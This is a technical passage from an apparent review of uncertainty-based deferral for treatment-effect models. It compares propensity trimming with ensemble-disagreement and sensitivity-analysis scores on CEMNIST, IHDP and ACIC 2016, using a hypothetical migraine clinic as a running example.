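Group DRO, a partial remedy, trains a network to minimise the loss in whichever group has the highest loss. In tests, it made accuracy more equal before deferral, and the worst group's accuracy then rose consistently with deferral, at a rate close to the reference's. Small gaps remained on two datasets, one of them the X-rays. The method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and hospital records often lack the relevant characteristic.

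For treatment effects, the corresponding check is to plot a separate root PEHE curve for each group, using the same score thresholds for everyone, and to report the share withheld in each group. Curves for small groups are noisy, so the evaluator should choose the groups in advance and repeat the simulation many times. Whether a high deferral rate harms a group also depends on what happens to deferred patients. Deferral may help them if an expert sees them the same day, but not if they wait six months.

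### Errors that every sampled model shares

A score based on disagreement cannot identify an error that all the sampled models make. Suppose the clinic tests its model on 1,000 simulated patients. For 20 of them, every sampled model is wrong by about six days in the same direction, so their squared errors are about 36, but their scores are among the lowest. The other 980 patients have a mean squared error of 2. The score ranks these patients well, so their mean squared error is 0.5 among the 480 with the lowest scores and 0.1 among the 80 with the lowest scores.

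| Deferral rate | Patients retained | Mean squared error | Share of the total error from the 20 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 2.68 | 27% |
| 50% | 500 | 1.92 | 75% |
| 90% | 100 | 7.28 | 99% |

At a deferral rate of 50%, the error has fallen by 28%, but all 20 of the worst errors remain and account for most of the total. An evaluator who stopped the curve at 50% would miss the steep rise after that.

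We can detect this problem by dividing each patient's squared error by the predicted variance. If the variances are right, this ratio averages about 1 throughout the ranking. If the 20 patients have a predicted variance of 0.1, their ratio is 360. When we average the ratio within each tenth of the ranking, the most certain tenth has an average of about 73, assuming that the other 80 patients there have correct variances. The problem would barely change the overall interval coverage because the 20 patients are only 2% of the test set.

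If the shared error is the same for everyone, the curve may have no suspicious rise. Suppose every estimate is two days too high, on top of errors that otherwise average zero. This adds 4 to the expected mean squared error at every deferral rate. A curve that would have fallen from 2.0 to 0.5 now falls from 6.0 to 4.5, and the ranking of the patients doesn't change.

Such errors can arise when all the sampled models share a wrong assumption about how the outcome depends on patients' characteristics. In *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) used a standard Bayesian model to estimate the average effect of a treatment in 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. The model's 95% intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time when its assumptions about the outcome were right, but 0.6% of the time when they were wrong. The typical error rose from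 about 0.07 to 0.40. More records would only narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

Their alternative does not rely on the outcome model alone. For each person, it calculates a stand-in for the treatment effect:

$$\hat Y = \hat\mu^1(x) - \hat\mu^0(x) + \left(\frac{t}{\hat p(x)} - \frac{1-t}{1-\hat p(x)}\right)\left(y - \hat\mu^t(x)\right)$$

Here $t$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated ones, $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated propensity score, and $y$ is the observed outcome. The first two terms are the outcome model's estimate. The rest corrects that estimate using the model's error for this person, with more weight on people whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. In large samples, the average of these stand-ins is close to the true average effect if either the outcome model or the propensity score is right.

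In the experiment with the wrong outcome model, the propensity model was right, and the new intervals contained the truth 97% of the time.

This correction has limits. Tuning the method's parameter for interval width brought coverage to about 96% on average in eight of nine simulated settings. In the ninth, which had poor overlap, tuning raised coverage only from 13% to 57%. On 1,000 simulated versions of the infant-health data, the tuned intervals contained the true average effect 69% of the time.

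These results are for average effects, so there are no individuals to rank. For CATEs, interval coverage ranged from 54% to 100% across the nine settings, though Javurek and colleagues had not optimised the model they used for this. A simulation can therefore make a model look better than it is if both use the same kind of formula. The evaluator should also simulate outcomes from formulas that the model cannot represent exactly, and check whether a different type of model, such as decision trees in place of a neural network, gives different estimates where the sampled models agree.

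A network can also make wrong predictions with low uncertainty for unfamiliar patients because it no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this "feature collapse" in models whose Gaussian process measures distance between a neural network's features. The training objective rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. Once the fit stops improving, training can still reduce the penalty by moving features closer together. An 85-year-old patient may then get the same features, and the same low uncertainty, as a 40-year-old.

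DUE limits this by approximately preserving distances. If $f(x)$ denotes the features for a person with characteristics $x$, the aim is that for any two people

$$L_1\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \le L_2\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

with $L_1$ above zero. The lower limit prevents different people from getting the same features, and the upper limit prevents small differences from becoming huge ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues caution that DUE does not guarantee this, because some steps in the network discard detail.

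They tested the idea by training models on CIFAR-10 photographs and measuring how well the models' uncertainty separated new CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. For an earlier method called SV-DKL, the probability that a house number had higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 photograph was 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

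The unconstrained version still classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, against 95.7% for the other version, so its accuracy was little indication of the problem. A deferral-rate curve drawn only from CIFAR-10 photographs could not have revealed it either, because it would have included no unfamiliar images. The clinic can run a similar test by training its model without patients over eighty and then including them in the test set. If the score works for unfamiliar patients, most of their predictions should be among the first withheld.

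## Withholding treatment recommendations where data are missing

The migraine clinic's records include hardly anyone over eighty, and none of the many heart patients in them took the drug. Jesson and colleagues argued that one uncertainty score can detect both kinds of gap. They then tested whether withholding recommendations based on this score works better than withholding them based on the propensity score, the usual way to deal with poor overlap.

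### Two gaps and one variance

Suppose the clinic uses a T-learner, which has one network for treated patients and another for untreated ones. The treated network can learn only from people who took the drug. By Bayes' rule, the share of those people who have characteristics $x$ is

$$p(x \mid t=1) = \frac{p(t=1 \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(t=1)}$$

The treated network learns from very few people with characteristics $x$ if such people are rare in the records, which makes $p(x)$ small, or if doctors hardly ever treat them, which makes the propensity score $p(t=1 \mid x)$ small. In both cases the network has to make predictions for people unlike those it learned from. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, so Jesson and colleagues describe a lack of overlap as a covariate shift that affects only one of the two networks.

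With a T-learner, the variance of the estimated effect is the sum of the two networks' variances, so it rises if either network lacks data. For example, a healthy 40-year-old with a variance of 0.01 for each outcome would have a total variance of 0.02, a heart patient with variances of 1.0 and 0.01 would have 1.01, and an 85-year-old with a variance of 1.0 for each outcome would have 2.0.

The propensity score estimates only how often doctors treat similar patients. A propensity model trained mostly on younger patients might give the 85-year-old a score of 40%, which looks safe even though the clinic has almost no data on people her age.

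### Propensity trimming and its rivals

Trimming, which drops everyone with an extreme propensity score, was designed for estimating average effects. Many methods for estimating an average weight each treated person by one divided by the propensity score, so a treated patient with a score of 2% counts as 50 people, and chance variation in her outcome can change the whole estimate. But this is no reason to think that the estimated effect for people like her is less accurate than for anyone else, if the records contain enough of them.

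Jesson and colleagues compared four policies for deciding whose recommendation to withhold:

- Uncertainty: withhold the people whose estimated effects vary most across 100 dropout draws.
- Propensity quantiles: set a lower and an upper limit on the propensity score so that the desired share of the training data lies between them.
- Propensity trimming: choose the limits by a published set of guidelines (Caliendo and Kopeinig, 2008).
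- Random deferral.

The propensity policies used a reasonably good model, a network of the same design as one half of the T-learner, tuned to give well-calibrated probabilities. A logistic regression did worse.

### Handwritten digits in place of patients

To show how trimming can go wrong, Jesson and colleagues built a dataset called CEMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image stands for a patient, and the digit determines how likely the patient is to be treated and what the outcome is.

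| Digit | Training images | Treated | Outcome if untreated | Outcome if treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6,000 | about 666 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | about 666 | all | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each other odd digit | about 666 | about 333 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each other even digit | about 666 | about 333 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The data contain no untreated twos, so nobody can learn the treatment effect for twos from other twos. A good policy should withhold recommendations for twos first and for nines last, because the effect for nines is the easiest to estimate. Only a ninth of the nines are treated, but that still leaves about 666 treated nines, twice as many as for any other digit except two, and more than 5,000 untreated ones.

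A simple formula shows what the propensity score misses. Suppose outcomes were noisy, with variance $\sigma^2$, and we estimated the effect for a group of $n$ people with propensity $e$ by subtracting the average untreated outcome from the average treated one. The variance of the estimate would be

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{ne} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-e)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,e(1-e)}$$

The denominator is about 593 for nines, 167 for each of the other digits, and zero for twos. The estimate for nines would therefore have less than a third of the variance of the estimate for fours, for example. A propensity policy leaves out $n$ and uses only $e(1-e)$, which is 0.10 for nines and 0.25 for fours, so it withholds the nines first.

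Jesson and colleagues suggest that a researcher who looked at the estimated propensity scores might reasonably set the limits at about 0.05 and 0.75. The upper limit correctly removes the twos. The lower limit removes nines whose estimated scores happen to fall below 0.05, and raising it to defer more cases removes more nines.

Whether this is worse than random deferral depends on how we count errors. The network can learn from the treated twos that their outcome is 1. Its prediction for an untreated two is a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the estimated effect will almost never be negative. The network will then correctly recommend treatment, although it has never seen an untreated two. Withholding the twos can greatly reduce root PEHE, but it may barely reduce the recommendation error rate.

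Suppose the model's recommendation is always right for twos, wrong for 0.1% of nines and wrong for 2% of the other digits. The error rate over all images is 0.9%, and withholding images at random doesn't change it. If we instead withhold half of the images, starting with the propensity scores furthest from 0.5, we remove all the twos and most of the nines, and the error rate on the rest rises to 1.8%. Withholding everything except the nines would lower it to 0.1%.

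Jesson and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, and the T-learner's recommendation error rate was significantly lower under the uncertainty policy than under the other three. For the BCEVAE, the network that infers hidden factors, root PEHE with half of the images withheld was 0.286 under random deferral, 0.226 under trimming and 0.033 under the uncertainty policy. The recommendation error rates were 1.1%, 0.7% and 0.0%. Trimming was therefore much worse than the uncertainty policy for this model, but better than random deferral. CEMNIST is a good demonstration that trimming can discard the easiest cases, but weaker evidence that it does worse than random deferral in practice.

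### Training on the treatment nobody received

Jesson and colleagues also proposed using negative sampling to raise the BCEVAE's uncertainty where overlap fails. Negative sampling trains a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs by giving it examples of them. This is usually impractical for images or medical records because there are too many possible unfamiliar inputs. Where overlap fails, however, the unfamiliar inputs are just the same people with the other treatment.

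The method adds a copy of each person in the training data, with the treatment label switched and no outcome. Training pushes the network's estimated distribution of that copy's hidden factors towards the prior, which is the distribution used when nothing is known about the person.

In a small illustration, negative sampling gave higher uncertainty where overlap failed and a sharper boundary around those cases. It gave no clear gain on CEMNIST. When the most uncertain half of the images was withheld, root PEHE was 0.037 (standard error 0.009) with negative sampling and 0.033 (standard error 0.007) without it.

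The test left little room for improvement, because the score already removed almost nine tenths of the error. Twos are also only 5.6% of the images, so at a deferral rate of 50%, a score withholds all of them as long as they are in the more uncertain half. A comparison at a deferral rate of about 6% would show whether the score with negative sampling ranks the twos as the most uncertain images.

### Infants and pregnant women

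The other tests use real people's characteristics. The Infant Health and Development Program was a randomised experiment that offered specialist home visits to premature infants with low birth weight and later measured their cognitive test scores. Jennifer Hill created the benchmark version, usually called IHDP, in 2011 by removing the treated children whose mothers were not white, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children. Because of this removal, the benchmark is no longer randomised and has no treated outcomes for children of non-white mothers. Jesson and colleagues followed the protocol of *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016), with simulated outcomes and 1,000 repetitions.

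They made a second version to test covariate shift. They removed all children of unmarried mothers, about half of the total, from the training data but kept them in the test data. They also hid the mother's marital status from the models. A logistic regression could predict marital status correctly from the other characteristics 75% of the time, so the excluded children looked somewhat different from the rest.

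The third dataset, ACIC 2016, comes from a competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. It has 4,802 observations and 58 characteristics from a study of pregnant women and their children. The organisers simulated the treatments as well as the outcomes.

The table gives root PEHE for the T-learner and for BART, the model built from many small decision trees.

| Test | Withheld | Model | Random | Trimming | Uncertainty |
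|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 10% | T-learner | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP | 10% | BART | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| IHDP, no unmarried mothers in training | 50% | T-learner | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| IHDP, no unmarried mothers in training | 50% | BART | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | T-learner | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | BART | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Jesson and colleagues tested six models on each of the three datasets, and the uncertainty policy had the lowest error in all 18 cases. Trimming had a lower error than random deferral in 13 cases, the same error in three and a higher error in two. It never lowered root PEHE by more than 0.2.

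We should expect trimming to fail when the children of unmarried mothers are missing from both the treated and the untreated group, because their absence doesn't move their propensity scores towards 0 or 1. The 85-year-old poses the same problem. With these children missing, withholding recommendations based on the T-learner's uncertainty score cut root PEHE by more than 40%.

Much of the error in these tests comes from a few children. Withholding 10% of the children cuts the T-learner's average mean squared error on the standard IHDP data from 1.00 to 0.49. If we treat these averages as coming from one test set, the withheld children accounted for about 56% of the total squared error. Any score that can identify such children will do well, but the result depends on seven or eight children in each test set of 75.

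The choice of model can matter more than the choice of deferral policy. On ACIC 2016, BART had a lower error when deferring people at random (root PEHE of 1.3) than the T-learner had when deferring the people with the most uncertain predictions (1.5).

### When deferral has a price

All of these comparisons assign no penalty to withholding a recommendation. In CEMNIST we can check how much this matters, because we know which treatment each image should get and which one it got. The recorded treatment was right for every image of a 2, for eight in nine images of a 9, and for only half of the images of other digits.

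Suppose every patient whose image is deferred gets the treatment recorded in the data, as if we sent them back to the doctor who treated such patients before. The model has the same hypothetical error rates as in the earlier example.

| Half of the images withheld by | Wrong treatment among retained images | Wrong treatment among all images |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (twos and the other digits) | 0.1% | 22.3% |
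| Random order | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Propensity (twos and most nines) | 1.8% | 5.8% |

The ranking of the policies reverses. The uncertainty policy keeps the nines, which the old doctors handled fairly well, and sends back the digits that they treated by tossing a coin. Deferring no images would be best, with 0.9% treated wrongly. If the deferred images went to an expert who always knew the right treatment, the uncertainty policy would be best again.

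Real doctors are somewhere in between, and they may take more care when a model withholds a recommendation. The experiments do show that the uncertainty score identifies the cases the model handles poorly. To decide whether to defer those cases, a clinic also needs to know how well its doctors would treat them.

Uri Shalit, a co-author of the 2020 paper, has since helped write guidance that takes this into account. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) count each deferred patient's outcome as the one the patient actually had under the doctors' care. They also recommend using both criteria, so that the model defers if the propensity score is extreme or if the uncertainty interval for the effect includes zero.

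They keep the propensity limits for two reasons. Nobody can reliably estimate the outcome of a treatment that similar patients almost never receive, and doctors who nearly always choose the same treatment for a certain kind of patient probably don't need a model's advice. In their study of 2,157 hospital stays for heart failure with kidney injury, they set the limits at 0.21 and 0.9, and 69 of the 530 stays in the test set (13%) fell outside them.

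The same limits would defer essentially every nine in CEMNIST if the estimated scores were accurate. Going by the recorded treatments, one in nine of them would then get the wrong treatment, although the model could have prevented nearly all of these mistakes. Gutman and colleagues advise setting the limits with the number of patients in each treatment group in mind, which would protect a large group like the nines. Their second reason also assumes that the doctors' habit is good. If doctors avoid a drug out of mistaken caution, patients with extreme scores would gain most from better evidence, though the records may contain too little of it.

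### How far to trust the benchmarks

No child's real test score enters the IHDP results, so the formula for the simulated outcomes matters a great deal. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, examined the version that most machine-learning papers use. The average outcomes are

$$\mu^0(x) = \exp\left((x + A)\beta\right), \qquad \mu^1(x) = x\beta - \omega$$

Here $A$ is a fixed offset. Each simulation draws new coefficients $\beta$, then sets $\omega$ so that the average effect among treated children is exactly 4. The simulations don't fix the spread of the effects, and the exponential makes it vary widely. Across 100 simulations, the standard deviation of the true effects in the test set ranged from 0.04 to 51.51.

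A plain average of root PEHE over such simulations depends mostly on a few of them. Suppose a method has an error of 0.5 in 99 simulations and 20 in the last one, which averages to 0.695. A second method with errors of 0.55 in the 99 and 10 in the last one averages 0.645, so it looks better even though it is less accurate in 99 of the 100 simulations.

Jesson and colleagues report plain averages too. The standard errors are small, so the overall gain is unlikely to be a fluke, but we can't tell from them how often the uncertainty policy won. Curth and van der Schaar suggest normalising the errors or comparing methods within each simulation. For deferral, an evaluator could report the share of simulations in which the uncertainty policy beat trimming.

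At the other extreme, some simulations are too easy because the effects hardly vary. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) points out that estimating each child's effect then reduces to estimating the average. If every child gains about four points, a model that recommends home visits for everyone makes no mistakes, so the recommendation error rate is uninformative.

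The formula may also favor a score based on variance. When Curth and van der Schaar compared networks with random forests, the large differences in the most variable simulations came from a few children at the steep end of the exponential. These children have unusual characteristics, so sampled models are likely to disagree about them. In a hospital, the worst errors may be spread among ordinary patients, and disagreement between models would be less help in finding them.

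Both benchmarks also favour certain types of model. On IHDP, networks had an advantage over forests, but after Curth and van der Schaar changed the formula to make the effect a simple linear function, a forest that estimates effects directly did best throughout. In ACIC 2016, the organisers converted 27 count variables into yes-or-no variables before simulating the outcomes. Trees can represent such splits naturally, and the networks improved substantially when given the converted variables.

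This probably explains part of the difference between BART and the T-learner, since BART also consists of trees. BART has nearly twice the T-learner's error on IHDP but a much lower error on ACIC 2016, so neither dataset establishes which model a clinic should use. The comparison between deferral policies is more reliable because each policy ranks the same model's predictions, and the uncertainty score outperformed the other policies with both kinds of model on both benchmarks.

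The comparison with trimming is also limited, because it tests trimming on a single pattern of overlap. *B-SLIM* (2026), which still uses IHDP, reports that all 100 datasets in the benchmark share the same children and treatment assignments. The 1,000 repetitions by Jesson and colleagues also kept the real treatments, though they varied the outcomes and the split between training and test data.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Jesson and colleagues quote a published root PEHE of 0.95 on IHDP for TARNet, the network with shared early layers. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report an average of 1.71 over five runs in *Uncertainty-Guided LLM Semantic Augmentation for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*. That difference is larger than most of the gains from deferral.

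### Newer models on the same data

Recent papers on these benchmarks have mostly tested whether uncertainty intervals have the right width. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.06 on IHDP and 0.04 on ACIC 2016. *Calibrated Inference for the Conditional Average Treatment Effect in the Few-Placebo Regime* (2026) kept only a few untreated children in IHDP and found that BART's estimates were the most accurate but its intervals contained the true effect too rarely. Neither result shows whether the least certain estimates were the least accurate.

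In *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models*, Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026) tested the 95% intervals of CausalPFN, a foundation model for treatment effects, on ACIC 2016. The intervals for the average effect over all 4,802 people contained the true value in only 20% of datasets. The usual calculation combines people's variances as if their errors were independent, but the errors are correlated, so they don't cancel out in the average. CausalPFN could still rank individuals well. But if many people share an error, withholding the most uncertain of them will leave much of that error in place.

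Xu and colleagues come closer to the original question. They trained a dropout network on IHDP to predict both treatment and outcome, then grouped the children by how uncertain the network was about each child's propensity score and effect. In one group the network predicted treatment badly but estimated effects well, and in another it did the reverse. They conclude that no single uncertainty score captures both problems, which is consistent with the 2020 finding that problems with the propensity score are a poor guide to errors in the effect. However, they used the scores to choose which children's data to enrich with a language model, and did not withhold any estimates.

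*Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions*, by Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), comes closest to a new version of the test. They choose a tolerance for error, such as two good days a month, and try to retain as many people as possible whose estimated effects are within that tolerance of the true effects, while limiting the expected share of retained people whose estimates are further off. This amounts to fixing an acceptable error on the retained set and finding how few people a score needs to defer.

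They used the same selection procedure to compare several scores, including the disagreement within an ensemble and the width of an uncertainty interval. Their own score comes from a separate model trained to predict the size of the error from a person's characteristics. On IHDP and a second semi-synthetic dataset, selecting people by this score retained more of those with accurate estimates than selecting by the other scores, with a similar share of inaccurate ones.

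Disagreement between models therefore outperformed the propensity score in 2020 but did worse than a score trained on estimated errors in 2026, probably because a model trained on errors can learn where all members of an ensemble make the same error. It needs observed outcomes for this, so it has little to learn from where a treatment is missing altogether. Lu and colleagues accordingly assume overlap and list poor overlap among the conditions that can make their method retain fewer people. For the clinic's heart patients, none of whom took the drug, disagreement may still be the better warning.

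## Withholding recommendations under hidden confounding

Models disagree about the heart patients because none of those patients took the drug. Hidden confounding can bias an estimate even when the records include both treated and untreated patients. Models can then agree on a badly biased estimate, so a score based on disagreement can rank it among the most certain.

### Why the models agree on a wrong effect

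Suppose many of the clinic's patients have the same recorded characteristics. Half of them have severe migraine and half have mild migraine, but the records leave out severity. Without the drug, mild cases average 20 good days a month and severe cases average 10. The drug adds four good days a month for everyone. Neurologists give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Share with severe migraine | Average good days |
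|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 80% | 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 24 = 16 |
| Did not take it | 20% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 |

A model that sees only the records will estimate that the drug costs these patients two good days, when it really adds four. If $u=1$ stands for severe migraine and $\delta$ is its effect on the outcome, the bias is

$$\delta\left[P(u=1 \mid t=1, x) - P(u=1 \mid t=0, x)\right]$$

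which is −10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −6 days. The number of records does not appear in this formula. If each patient's good days also vary from month to month with a variance of 9, the standard error of the estimate is one day with 100 patients and 0.1 days with 10,000. With more data, the models therefore agree more closely on −2, and the variance score falls from 1 to 0.01. The clinic would withhold these recommendations last.

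The noise in the outcomes is not a reliable warning either. Among patients who took the drug, the number of good days has a variance of 25. Severity contributes 16 of this and ordinary monthly variation contributes 9, but the records show only the total. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, point out that without further assumptions it is generally impossible to tell how much of this variance is due to confounding. A factor that affects the outcome but not who gets the drug adds variance without adding bias.

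### From a limit on confounding to an interval

Jesson and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the strength of the confounding and calculate which effects are possible within it. They use the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006. Let $e(x)$ be the propensity score based on the recorded characteristics, and $e(x,u)$ the score we would get if we also knew the hidden factor. The model assumes that the odds of treatment under the two scores differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$:

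$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e(x,u)}{1-e(x,u)} \bigg/ \frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} \le \Gamma$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the migraine example, half the patients take the drug, so the overall odds of taking it are 1. The odds are 4 for severe cases and 1/4 for mild ones, so the smallest $\Gamma$ that fits is 4.

Another group of patients illustrates how $\Gamma$ turns an estimate into an interval. Half of them take the drug and have 12, 18 or 24 good days, in equal numbers. The others have 8, 14 or 20, also in equal numbers. The averages are 18 and 14, so the estimated effect is four days.

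If there is no hidden confounding, each patient who took the drug stands for two people, namely herself and a similar patient who didn't take it. But perhaps the patients who do well on the drug were less likely to get it, and should count for more. With $\Gamma = 2$, each patient's true propensity could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, so she could stand for as few as 1.5 people or as many as 3. The average with the drug is highest if the patients with 24 good days count for 3 and the others for 1.5:

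$$\frac{1.5 \times 12 + 1.5 \times 18 + 3 \times 24}{1.5 + 1.5 + 3} = 19.5$$

Reversing the weights gives the lowest average, 16.5 days. The same calculation for patients without the drug gives a range of 12.5 to 15.5 days. The effect could therefore be anywhere from 16.5 − 15.5 = 1 day to 19.5 − 12.5 = 7 days.

In general, the weight of a treated person lies between

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{e(x)} - 1\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta = 1 + \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{e(x)} - 1\right)$$

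The upper bound is a weighted average that gives weight $\beta$ to every outcome above some threshold and $\alpha$ to the rest, using whichever threshold makes the average largest. Kallus, Mao and Zhou calculated such intervals in 2019 by taking weighted averages over similar people in the data. Jesson and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict the distribution of outcomes, draw samples from it, and search for the threshold among those samples. The predicted distribution is a mixture of normal distributions, because a hidden yes-or-no factor such as severity can give the outcomes two peaks.

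For the first group of migraine patients, the narrowest interval that allows for $\Gamma = 4$ runs from about −6.4 to 4.2 days. It barely contains the true effect of four days, and it includes both negative and positive effects, so we can't tell from it whether the drug helps. With $\Gamma = 1$, the interval would shrink to the wrong estimate of −2 days.

### The smallest $\Gamma$ that reaches zero

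This interval allows for hidden confounding but not for missing data. If none of the heart patients took the drug, a network can still predict some distribution of outcomes for them, and the interval built from it may look reassuringly narrow. Jesson and colleagues therefore calculate the interval separately for each model in an ensemble. They average the lower ends and subtract two standard deviations:

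$$\underline{\tau}(x;\Gamma) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\underline{\tau}_\omega(x;\Gamma)\right] - 2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\omega\left[\underline{\tau}_\omega(x;\Gamma)\right]}$$

Here $\underline{\tau}_\omega$ is the lower end according to model $\omega$. The upper end is extended in the same way. The interval is wide if the assumed confounding is strong, the models disagree, or both.

A deferral-rate curve requires a single uncertainty score per person, but the interval's width depends on $\Gamma$, which is unknown. Jesson and colleagues avoid choosing a $\Gamma$ by finding, for each person, the smallest value at which the interval reaches zero. At that value, the data no longer determine whether treatment helps or harms. They first withhold recommendations for the people with the lowest values, because even weak confounding could overturn those recommendations.

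Two patients have outcomes spread as in the last example, and each comes from a group in which half take the drug. Before we allow for disagreement between the models, each patient's interval extends $12(\Gamma-1)/(\Gamma+2)$ days on either side of the estimate. We assume the models disagree as much about the ends of the interval as about the estimate.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
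| Estimated effect (days) | 6 | 1 |
| Standard deviation across models | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Variance score | 2.25 | 0.04 |
| Estimate divided by its standard deviation | 4 | 5 |
| $\Gamma$ at which the interval reaches zero, ignoring disagreement | 4.0 | 1.27 |
| $\Gamma$ at which the widened interval reaches zero | 2.0 | 1.16 |

For the first patient, the widening covers three of the six days, and confounding has to account for the other three, which is exactly how far the interval extends at $\Gamma = 2$ (12 × 1/4 = 3 days). For the second patient, confounding has to account for only 0.6 days.

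Ranking by variance withholds the first patient's recommendation before the second's, while ranking by $\Gamma$ does the opposite. Almost all the models predict that the second patient gains a day, but a hidden factor that moved her chance of getting the drug from 50% to 54% or 46% could cancel the gain. For the first patient, such a factor would have to move the chance to 67% or 33%.

Some people will have an estimate within two standard deviations of zero, so their interval already includes zero at $\Gamma = 1$ and they all tie for the lowest score. To draw the curve at low deferral rates, the evaluator needs a second way to order them, such as by the estimate divided by its standard deviation.

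The score measures how much confounding a recommendation could withstand, not how much is present. Two patients with identical records get the same score even if severity influenced the treatment of only one of them. Strong confounding can also push an estimate away from zero and so raise its score. In the example above, an estimate of −6 days with a standard deviation of 0.1 would score 3.8, so the clinic would keep that recommendation longer than the other two. If the true $\Gamma$ for that group is above 3.8, the drug might still help. The ranking therefore works best where confounding is about equally strong for everyone.

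Using a fixed $\Gamma$ instead of a ranking requires guessing its value, and a guess that is too low can make the policy much worse. Jesson and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they set the true $\Gamma$. Their policy treated people only if the whole interval indicated a benefit. They measured the mean squared gap between the average outcome under this policy and under the best possible one, multiplied by 100. When the true $\Gamma$ was about 4.5, assuming 1.6 gave an error of 4.36, compared with 0.29 for the correct value. When the true $\Gamma$ was 1.6, assuming 4.5 gave an error of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for the correct value.

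### The infant-health data with one characteristic hidden

Jesson and colleagues returned to IHDP, the infant-health benchmark, to test the score with a deferral-rate curve. They hid the mother's marital status at the child's birth from the models but used it to simulate the outcomes. They chose marital status because it is associated with treatment and splits the mothers almost evenly, so married and unmarried mothers are both likely to appear in every training and test set.

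In the original formula, each characteristic has a 60% chance of having no effect on the outcome. Jesson and colleagues gave marital status a coefficient between 0.1 and 0.5, so it always has an effect. The untreated outcome is an exponential function, so having a married mother multiplies its average by 1.1 to 1.6. Having a married mother adds at most half a point to the treated outcome.

They compared four policies:

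- Ignorance: withhold the people with the lowest $\Gamma$, using the interval widened by disagreement between ten networks.
- Sensitivity: use the same rule without the widening.
- Kernel sensitivity: use the same rule with the interval of Kallus, Mao and Zhou, which also leaves out disagreement between models.
- Uncertainty: use the epistemic score from the 2020 paper, which makes no allowance for confounding.

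Jesson and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 75 test children each and plotted the recommendation error rate among the retained children. As the deferral rate rose, the error rate fell moderately under the uncertainty policy. It also fell under the sensitivity policy, and the ignorance policy did better than the sensitivity policy. The kernel method performed poorly, which they attribute to the number of characteristics.

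The comparison between ignorance and sensitivity is the cleanest because the two policies differ only in the widening. This comparison is good evidence that disagreement between models adds information even when the score already allows for confounding. That makes sense for IHDP, where some kinds of children are rare or missing from one of the treatment groups.

The advantage over the uncertainty policy is harder to interpret. The $\Gamma$ score depends on both the width of the interval and the estimate's distance from zero, which suits an error rate that counts only wrong signs. The 2020 method ranks by variance alone. The 2021 paper does not make clear whether its uncertainty policy did the same or also considered the distance from zero. If it used variance alone, the $\Gamma$ score could have beaten it even without hidden confounding.

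A fifth policy could rank children by the estimate divided by its standard deviation, which uses the distance from zero but assumes $\Gamma = 1$. Any advantage the ignorance policy still had over this one would come from its allowance for confounding. Running all five policies again with marital status included in the models' inputs would show whether that advantage disappears when the confounding is removed.

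Hiding marital status also causes errors unrelated to confounding. Suppose its coefficient is 0.3, and a child of an unmarried mother would average 4 points without treatment. An otherwise identical child of a married mother would average 1.4 points more without treatment but only 0.3 points more with it, so the effect of treatment is 1.1 points smaller for that child. A model without marital status as an input has to give both children the same estimate, and this would be true even if treatment were assigned at random. Some of the errors on the curve may therefore come from missing information about the children rather than from bias.

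### Narrower intervals and a repeat of the test

Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, repeated the experiment but calculated the interval differently. They point out that the 2021 interval is valid but not sharp. It contains every effect consistent with the data and the assumed $\Gamma$, but also some that are not.

In the example with 12, 18 and 24 good days, the estimated effect of four days reaches zero at $\Gamma = 2.5$ under the 2021 method, before any widening. The weights are then 1.4, 1.4 and 3.5, which average 2.1. But half of the patients took the drug, so the weights of those who took it must average exactly 2. The 2021 method does not enforce this, and its interval runs from 0 to 8 days. The sharp interval, which does enforce it, runs from 0.4 to 7.6 days.

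Oprescu and colleagues calculate the sharp upper bound for the average outcome with treatment as

$$e(x)\,\mu^1(x) + (1-e(x))\left[\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mu^1(x) + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)C^+(x)\right]$$

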